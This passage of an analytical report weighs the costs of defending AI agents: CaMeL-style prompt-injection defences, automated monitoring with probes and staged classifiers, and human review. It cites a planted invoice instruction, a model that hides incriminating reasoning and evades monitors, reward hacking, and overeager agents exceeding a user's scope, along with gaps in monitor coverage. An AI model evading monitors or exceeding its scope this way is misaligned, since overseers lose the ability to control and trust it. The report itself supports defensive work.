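1. A first model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total and emails it to the accountant.
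2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the total.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents an extension of CaMeL, describes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the firm's policies.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it. But it can only return a wrong total, because the program has no step that sends the customer list.

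*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with "comparable task performance". Later tests found much larger losses in performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It completed 59 of the tasks, with slightly weaker protection.

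Some of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies and tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Five models completed an average of 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points. The first model also has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to document every tool's output format in advance. Each tool needs only a modest amount of one-time work, but the total also grows with n.

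The data policies can reduce task completion even more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports three runs of CaMeL on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. But only 1 of 240 attacks succeeded with the policies off, so the policies had very few attacks to prevent in this test.

The same paper presents a successor called Randori, which first runs its program in a simulated world, where it can safely learn from its errors. It can also declare in advance that it will trust certain outside data. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, Randori completed 75% of the tasks and resisted all but 2 of 432 attacks. It appears to be a large improvement, though it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and each declaration of trust weakens its guarantee. Because there were so few tasks, the completion rate has a margin of error of about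 19 points either way.

How much protection a firm gets in return for the lost work depends partly on its model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack tests, CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Against GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. They warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model tested on a large scale. A firm with a strong model is therefore giving up work mostly to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

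CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. If the same ratios held for the one-hour session priced earlier, the bill for Claude Opus 5.5 would rise from $0.50 to $1.38. That would add about $880 over 1,000 sessions, compared with $80 for hosting the sandboxes.

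Suppose CaMeL also leaves 134 more of the 1,000 tasks unfinished, as a loss of 13.4 points implies, and a person paid $45 an hour needs 20 minutes to finish each one. That labor would cost $2,010, more than twice as much as the extra tokens and 25 times as much as the sandboxes. The cost would be much lower if the tasks are trivial or nobody needs to finish them.

The losses are larger still when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program that handles possible cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks in advance. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. The design kept up to 57%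 of a frontier model's performance with five attempts at each task, but only 28% on the first attempt.

The defence used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent without it. Fides, an alternative design that calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, which work only if a tool has a definite meaning. For example, a click may log the user in or delete a file, depending on where it lands.

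The number of tasks the agent completed depended heavily on the planning model. GPT-5 did best of nine planners, completing 12 of 17 test tasks, while weaker planners often failed because they left out fallbacks for unexpected screens. Better planners should therefore recover some of the lost work, but they can't help with tasks whose instructions are in the untrusted data, such as carrying out the requests in a customer's email.

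## How much computing does automated monitoring take?

People can't check everything an agent does with a browser or an email account, so automated monitors do most of the checking. The operator pays for every token a monitor reads or writes. The monitoring cost per agent, m in the cost model, therefore depends on what the monitor reads, how often it reads, and how expensive its model is.

### What a monitor reads

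The shortest record of an agent's work is its list of actions: the commands it ran, the tools it called and the results that came back. Any firm that runs an agent can keep this record, but it doesn't always show why the agent took an action. When the online shop's agent deletes a folder of tests, the command looks the same whether the folder was no longer needed or contained a test the agent couldn't pass.

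Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It also takes more computing. If an agent writes 700 tokens of reasoning for every 300 tokens of commands and results, a monitor that reads everything processes more than three times as many tokens as one that reads only the commands and results.

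Some of the cost of readable reasoning is part of the cost of running the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, finds that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. An operator can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get the same ability and easier monitoring, but use more computing overall. The extra spending counts as an agent cost, so a firm that measures overhead as monitoring costs divided by agent costs could see its overhead fall while it spends more to make monitoring easier.

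Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. As a partial remedy, *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests letting a weak monitor use more computing when it watches a strong agent, which would keep up detection by raising m.

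Third, a monitor can read the model's internal activity. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the basic method, the linear probe. Researchers collect labelled examples of good and bad behaviour and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the model computes while processing each example. They fit a formula that gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of bad behaviour.

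A probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each layer holds 8,192 numbers per token, the model needs about 70 billion multiplications per token and the probe about 8,192, so the probe adds roughly a ten-millionth to the work. Tillman and Mossing also discuss a variant that first gives the model a description of what to look for and then probes the resulting activations. This saves less computation because the model has to process extra text.

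Probes can also detect things that are not apparent from the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models, cites a finding that probes defend better than language models against attacks written in cipher. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, built probes to detect reward hacking in agents, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes detect this efficiently in real time.

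An ordinary firm that rents a model over the internet can't run probes itself, because it has no access to the model's activations. The online shop gets probes only if the model's provider runs them.

### Before the action or afterwards

A monitor that must approve each action before it happens can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each check. If every check takes two seconds, a task of 200 actions takes nearly seven minutes longer. Checking only the actions that cross the sandbox boundary, which made up 7.2% of the total in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, would reduce the delay to about half a minute.

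A monitor that runs alongside the agent causes no delay, but it can flag an action too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for developers, describes such a monitor. It checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that an action may finish before the conversation is stopped, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action.

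False alarms still delay work under this arrangement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the checks will occasionally slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. People who use ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue. Agents running through OpenAI's programming interface stop, and the documentation says there is no general way to resume the conversation. A false alarm near the end of a long task could therefore waste most of the work.

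For its internal research, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take 360 more steps in that hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the agent could do.

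### What it costs to reread the history

A monitor uses the least computing when it reads the record of a session once, after the session ends. A monitor that works during the session often has to reread the same text repeatedly, because the meaning of a step can depend on earlier ones. For example, sending a file to an outside address may be harmless unless the agent copied customer passwords into it 100 steps earlier.

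Suppose each step adds k tokens to the record and the task has T steps. At step t the full history is tk tokens long. A monitor that reads the full history at every step therefore reads

k + 2k + 3k + … + Tk = kT(T + 1)/2

tokens. With 200 steps of 1,000 tokens, that makes 20.1 million tokens, although the finished record is only 200,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading.

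The agent also rereads its own history to choose each step, so its cost grows with the square of the task's length, just as the monitor's does. Long tasks therefore don't by themselves make monitoring unaffordable relative to running the agent. The table below uses the list prices quoted earlier for an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 per million tokens read, $20 per million written) and a monitor priced like Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1 per million read). For simplicity, it assumes that the agent writes all 1,000 tokens of each step itself and that the monitor's short verdicts are free.

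| Steps | Tokens the monitor reads | Monitor | Agent | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210,000 | $0.21 | $1.16 | 18% |
| 100 | 5,050,000 | $5.05 | $21.80 | 23% |
| 200 | 20,100,000 | $20.10 | $83.60 | 24% |

The overhead climbs a little and then levels off just below 25%, the ratio of the monitor's reading price to the agent's. So for long tasks, the overhead depends mainly on this ratio and hardly at all on the number of steps.

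That result depends on the agent and the monitor being charged for input tokens in the same way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists prompt caching among the features of its models. With caching, the provider temporarily stores the processed history and charges less to reuse it. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent's bill for 200 steps falls from $83.60 to about $12. A monitor that also uses caching costs $2.19, an overhead of 18%, while one that doesn't costs $20.10, an overhead of 168%. The timing of checks also matters because caches expire. The guide tells developers moving from older models to set the cache lifetime to 30 minutes, so having a monitor reread a session an hour later would probably cost the full price.

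An operator can also have the monitor read less. These are the costs for the 200-step task without caching:

| What the monitor reads | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, every step | 20,100,000 | $20.10 |
| Last ten steps, every step | 1,955,000 | $1.96 |
| Full history, every 20 steps | 1,100,000 | $1.10 |
| Full history, once at the end | 200,000 | $0.20 |

Each saving weakens the protection in a different way. A monitor that sees only ten steps at a time can't connect a password read at step 5 with an upload at step 150. If the monitor checks every 20 steps, an agent can take up to 19 more actions before the monitor reads the first bad one. A single check at the end takes a hundredth of the computing needed to check every step, but it can't prevent any damage the agent does during the task.

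### Staged monitoring

Probes and language models work well together because a probe can check everything with very little computation, and a language model can judge the cases that look doubtful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces this design to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on finding objects in images. Their first layer used little computation to reject the vast majority of uninteresting cases, so the heavier computation was needed only for the ambiguous ones.

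Suppose the first stage costs c₁ and passes on a share p₁ of what it checks. The second stage costs c₂ and passes on a share p₂ of what reaches it, and the third costs c₃. All activity pays for the first stage, a share p₁ also pays for the second, and a share p₁p₂ also pays for the third. The average cost is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

A convenient measure is each monitor's computing as a percentage of the agent's own. In the following invented example, a probe and some supporting software use 1%, a language model that reads the flagged activity uses 50%, and an agent that investigates the remaining cases uses 500%, since it may reread the whole session and query other systems.

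| | p₁ | p₂ | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | 5% | 10% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Broader tasks, more flags | 20% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Broader tasks, both stages less certain | 20% | 20% | 1% | 10% | 20% | 31% |
| Everything escalated | 100% | 100% | 1% | 50% | 500% | 551% |

Staging makes it possible to use an investigator that takes five times as much computing as the work it investigates. It also makes the overhead sensitive to the share of work escalated at each stage. The overhead is five times as large in the third row as in the first, although no stage takes more computing per item checked.

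Broader tasks are likely to raise those shares even if the agents behave just as well. Suppose one action in 10,000 is misconduct, and the first stage flags 90% of misconduct and 5% of harmless actions. Of 10,000 actions, it flags about 501, of which about 500 are harmless. The false positive rate therefore determines p₁ almost entirely. A probe trained on programming examples may give less certain scores when the agent moves on to reconciling invoices or answering customers, which would send more harmless actions to the second stage.

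The operator can respond by making the first stage less sensitive, but later stages can't catch what an earlier one lets through. If three stages catch 90%, 95% and 95% of the misconduct that reaches them, the whole system catches 81%. A better response is to collect examples from the new kind of work and refit the probe. That moves part of the cost of variety into F, the fixed cost. The operator has to repeat the work when it switches to a new model, because the new model's activations are different.

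A probe can itself work in stages. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes one that starts with a simple weighted sum and adds more complicated terms only when the simpler result is uncertain. On Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the accuracy of the full probe while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear one. But because a probe already takes so little compute, an operator can save the most money by sending fewer cases to the monitor's second stage.

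### How Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%

The best-documented saving in computing from staging comes from the filters Anthropic uses to stop people from extracting dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing what is and isn't allowed, generated synthetic examples from it and trained two classifiers on them, one to screen users' messages and the other to screen Claude's answers.

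*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip for running language models, collects published results on classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

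Anthropic calculated that overhead from token counts, using the average question and answer lengths in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. The input classifier read the question and produced a single token, while the output classifier read the answer and produced none. For alternative classifiers that reasoned in writing before deciding, the calculation also had to include every token of reasoning. Both final classifiers therefore used little computing per token they read, but they read every exchange, even though almost all are harmless.

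*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a probe to check every exchange and a small external classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to read only the exchanges the probe flags. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination could resist more attacks than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computing. By the formula above, a hundredfold saving means the probe flags at most about 1% of exchanges.

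A system can be more robust even though it skips most of the checks that take the most computing. The paper finds that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do. Both should therefore seldom flag the same harmless exchange, so the designers can make each stage more sensitive without refusing more harmless questions. In these tests, they set every system to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in a set of ordinary conversations.

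*Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that the newer system takes about 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The 1% and the earlier 23.7% aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic calculated the earlier figure before Opus 4.0 existed, and the same classifier takes a smaller share of computing when the model it monitors uses more. But the hundredfold saving was measured against the same small classifier, so most of the improvement is probably real.

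Monitoring agents is likely to take more than 1%, because these classifiers screen conversations for harmful content, which is easier than judging an agent's long course of action. Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden whoever asks for them, and they usually appear within one exchange, but whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what the user asked for, perhaps 150 steps earlier. A first stage that can't determine whether an action is allowed will escalate more often, which raises p₁, and the second stage will have more text to process, which raises c₂.

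*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, notes that Anthropic's system and Google DeepMind's probes are both aimed at misuse by people, and that neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade the probes. Misuse is also harder to detect in some fields than in others. Google DeepMind tries to detect when a model is helping with cyberattacks, and known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

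### OpenAI's 20%

The only figure here for monitoring agents at a frontier laboratory is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.) Five months earlier, the company was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026). The August system instead works in stages. Activation classifiers, which are detectors in the same family as probes, run on every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to increasingly capable automated investigators. These investigators examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards.

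On 29 October, OpenAI published the fuller account it had promised, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It divides the system into four automated layers: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The fourth layer adds a term, p₁p₂p₃c₄, to the cost formula. The staff who respond after these layers add to h, the cost of human review.

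The August system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts a model based on how well it scores on tasks. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking ability and also began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on its internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs.

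The 20% is a share of the inference that the system monitors, not of OpenAI's total computing. The company didn't say what share of its total computing that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored inference were 30% of the total, monitoring would take another 6%, and if it were 5%, monitoring would take another 1%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, but that doesn't narrow the range much.

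The overhead on a training run is also lower than 20%, because only the model's attempts at tasks count as inference. If the attempts use 70% of a run's computing and the adjustments 30%, monitoring adds 14% to the run. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Based on the escalation formula, this may be because a model that practises hacking in training will set off the first stage far more often than one that practises arithmetic.

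A spokesperson told The Register, according to The Next Web, that the 20% reflected internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. Two weeks after the August account, OpenAI released Astra to the public with similar monitoring of all tool-using inference. Its *Safety overview* describes the compute this monitoring uses only as "significant". The percentage for customers could be lower than 20%, since most of their tasks are less suspicious than a hacking evaluation. It could also be higher, because their tasks are more varied and the monitor has less information about what they intend.

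If a 20% overhead applied to the one-hour Opus session priced earlier, monitoring would cost 10 cents, slightly more than the sandbox. At 1%, it would cost half a cent. In both cases the total grows in proportion to the number of agents, so on this evidence adding more of the same agents doesn't raise the percentage overhead, though giving them more varied work probably does.

### Paying for coverage

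These percentages apply only to the activity that an operator monitors. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers, and a firm monitors half of its agents' work, monitoring adds 10% to the firm's total agent bill. Monitoring only a quarter of the work would reduce that to 5%, so a low monitoring bill may just mean low coverage.

Outsiders have estimated coverage at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by two people, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' prompts, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, before the August changes.

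According to estimates reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), about 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that staff ran through the Responses API, OpenAI's general programming interface, on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the share was between 75% and 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Raising coverage to 100% would take a third more computing if it started at 75%, but only about 6% more if it started at 94%.

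Closing such gaps takes engineering as well as computing. One connection to the monitor covers nearly everything in Codex because it is a single product, whereas teams using a general interface can each build their agents differently. OpenAI's customer documentation shows the same difficulty. The company monitors requests through the Responses API, but it can automatically stop a conversation only if the request uses certain features that let the system recognise requests from the same conversation. The system does not cover requests through Chat Completions, an older interface.

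Srikumar and Nguyen recommend low coverage where little is at stake. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loans. They complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. They also point to network security, where operators moved to sampling, for example recording one data packet in every thousand.

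Sampling works for misconduct that recurs. If a monitor reads a random 1% of sessions and always recognises misconduct, it has a 63% chance of finding a problem that occurs in 100 different sessions, but only a 1% chance of finding one that occurs in a single session. An operator can therefore use sampling to learn that its agents tend to skip tests, but sampling would be a poor defence against a single transfer of the customer database.

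### Storing the logs

The cost of logging everything at Srikumar and Nguyen's bank would depend on what the bank saves. The finished record of the 200-step task has 200,000 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes of text at four characters per token. The table shows the cost of keeping a million such sessions at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for plain cloud storage.

| What the operator keeps | Per session | Million sessions | Monthly cost |
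|---|---|---|---|
| Each step once | 0.8 MB | 0.8 TB | $16 |
| The full history sent to the model at every step | 80 MB | 80 TB | $1,600 |
| Activations from one layer | 3.3 GB | 3,300 TB | $66,000 |

Storing text is therefore nearly free if the operator saves each step only once. Saving every request in full costs 100 times as much because each request repeats the earlier steps, just as rereading does. Activations take about 4,000 times as much space as the text, which is a good reason to run probes live and discard the activations. Screenshots from agents that operate a computer would also take far more space than text.

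Having a model priced like Haiku 4.5 read each of the million sessions once would cost $200,000, while storing them costs $16 a month. So for text, Srikumar and Nguyen's claim that the expense becomes impractical is more convincing for analysis than for storage. If privacy rules allow it, a bank could keep every session and analyse only the risky ones, plus any that later turn out to matter.

Some customers don't allow their AI provider to keep records. OpenAI's documentation says that alerts for requests under its Zero Data Retention terms may not include the reason for the flag. OpenAI also tells all developers that its alerts aren't a complete audit history, and that they should keep their own records of tool calls. A firm that wants to find out afterwards what its agent did has to pay for at least one set of logs itself.

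## Can human reviewers keep up?

A person takes longer than a monitor to read the same record, costs far more per hour, and gets tired. The cost of human review, h in the cost model, depends on how many decisions reach people and how long each one takes. Its value depends on how often reviewers notice that something is wrong, and a firm can't tell from their hours whether they would stop a bad action.

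### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code originally needed its user's approval for most operations other than reading files and running a few safe commands. People who have to click "approve" often may stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in its account of how it contains Claude that users approved about 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

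In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Part of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

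As users become less attentive, they stop fewer dangerous actions in the same amount of review time. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer. A user who stops 17% of the dangerous ones spends about 16 hours answering prompts for each one stopped. At 5%, it takes about 56 hours. The firm's records look the same in both cases because they show a person's approval beside every action.

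Many users have stopped reviewing most commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive reviewer can't see from the prompt.

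In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners similarly described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and clicking through familiar prompts. A firm therefore shouldn't widen an agent's permissions just because its users always approve a certain kind of request.

Showing fewer prompts should help. The sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, so a user could spend six times as long on each remaining prompt without losing any time overall. But people may not take that extra time. Participants in Yan's group with standing rules saw fewer prompts than the group without rules, yet they had approved by hand 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in their group.

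Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run entirely on automatic approval, and that interventions rise only slightly with experience. Interrupting takes less time than approving every action, but the user has to notice that the agent is going wrong, and may notice only after the damage is done. Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

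### Letting a model approve instead

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approvals to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it should block, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.

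The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, it reviews it again, reasoning in writing before deciding. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
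|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The often-quoted 83% catch rate corresponds to a 17% miss rate and is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

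Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring their approval as well as auto mode's would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while bringing back every interruption that auto mode is meant to remove. An expert who read each command carefully would presumably catch more of the commands that auto mode misses, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

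False alarms also interrupt people less in auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic reports that teams and companies using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although the teams that adopt it may differ from the rest in other ways. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

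Results were much worse in an independent test of less obvious cases. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the task's scope and blocked 19 of the 52 that were within it. The checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35.

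These commands weren't dangerous in themselves. A user might ask an agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets without saying that other people's files should stay. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong wasn't in the request or any tool's output. More capable checking models didn't solve the problem. The user often knows the missing rule, so asking them can be worth the interruption if the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

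Stating the rule at the start worked better still. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request and checked the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its rate of wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% is from a repeat of the original test, in which the checker missed 16 of the 24 actions instead of 13.) When the three agents reran the tasks with the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers could use the benchmark's answers to write the statements, and a busy user might not think of a restriction until the agent breaks it.

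### How many alerts can a team handle?

A firm that doesn't ask people to approve every action can ask them to examine only what a monitor flags. Imagine that its agents take a million actions a day and that the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That produces 1,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, they take 83 hours, or the working day of about ten full-time reviewers. In general, if the agents take A actions a day, the false positive rate is f and each alert takes t minutes, the firm needs

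A × f × t / 480

reviewers working eight-hour days. The next table keeps the million actions and the five minutes, and prices the reviewers' time at $45 an hour. The last two rates are those of auto mode, with both checks and with only the quick one, as if every block went to a person.

| False positive rate | Alerts per day | Reviewers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | $375 |
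| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | $3,750 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 42 | $15,000 |
| 8.5% | 85,000 | 885 | $318,750 |

A million actions is 5,000 tasks of 200 steps each. At $12 per task, the price worked out earlier for Claude Opus 5.5 with caching, the agents cost $60,000 a day. Human review adds 6% to that cost if the false positive rate is 0.1%, and 25% if it is 0.4%. At a rate of 8.5%, the reviewers cost more than five times as much as the agents.

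Real staffing has to be somewhat higher. If the agents also run at weekends, an operator would need about 15 reviewers on 40-hour weeks instead of ten, even before allowing for holidays. Reviewers also need spare time, because alerts don't arrive evenly. In the standard textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and a varying handling time that averages five minutes, an alert waits an average of 20 minutes for a single reviewer who is busy 80% of the time. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 95 minutes. With ten reviewers sharing one queue, each busy 95% of the time, it is about eight minutes. Large operators therefore have an advantage, since a bigger team can work closer to full capacity without leaving agents idle for long.

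If the fleet grows tenfold and the firm hires 90 more reviewers, the overhead stays at 6%. If the firm keeps the same ten people, the false positive rate has to fall tenfold, to 0.01%. The firm could flag only the most suspicious actions, but it would miss more misconduct, as the two stages of auto mode illustrate. It could buy a better monitor, or put another automated check between the monitor and the people, which moves some of the cost from h to m. Or the reviewers could spend 30 seconds on each alert instead of five minutes, which costs nothing extra, but they may end up clicking "approve" without properly checking the action.

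Additional automated checks can greatly reduce the load. In OpenAI's Codex snapshot, there were three questions to the user per 10,000 actions. At that rate, a million actions a day would produce 300 questions. Answering them at five minutes each would take 25 hours, or about three people's working day.

### Why nearly every alert is false

As with the first stage of a staged monitor, rare misconduct means that most alerts are false. If a share r of actions is misconduct, and the monitor catches a share d of it and wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions, then the share of alerts that are real is

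rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose ten in every million actions are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. For every million actions, it raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly. If only one action in a million is bad, about one alert in 1,100 is real.

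This affects reviewers' attention as well as how many reviewers are needed. If agents take ten bad actions a day, each of the ten reviewers sees about one real case daily. If they take one, each reviewer sees a real case roughly every 11 working days and dismisses about 100 false ones on each day in between, which produces approval fatigue.

Misconduct that the monitor flags can still slip past the reviewer. If the monitor catches 90% of misconduct and the reviewer does no better than Anthropic's testers, together they catch only about 12%. Trained staff who know that a monitor has flagged something should do much better than people clicking through routine prompts, but a firm can't know how much better without testing them.

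### OpenAI's thousand alerts

OpenAI's results with its internal coding agents look far better than the example. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. The monitor checked each session within 30 minutes of it ending and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

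If there were 30 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 30,000 sessions (about 0.003%), or fewer than seven a day. Even if each took an hour to investigate, one person could almost handle them. So human reviewers can keep up with a very large number of sessions, at least when the monitor is a strong model that can read the agent's reasoning. The workload would be larger if staff also examined lower-severity alerts. Because a session can contain hundreds of actions, this rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.1% per action used above.

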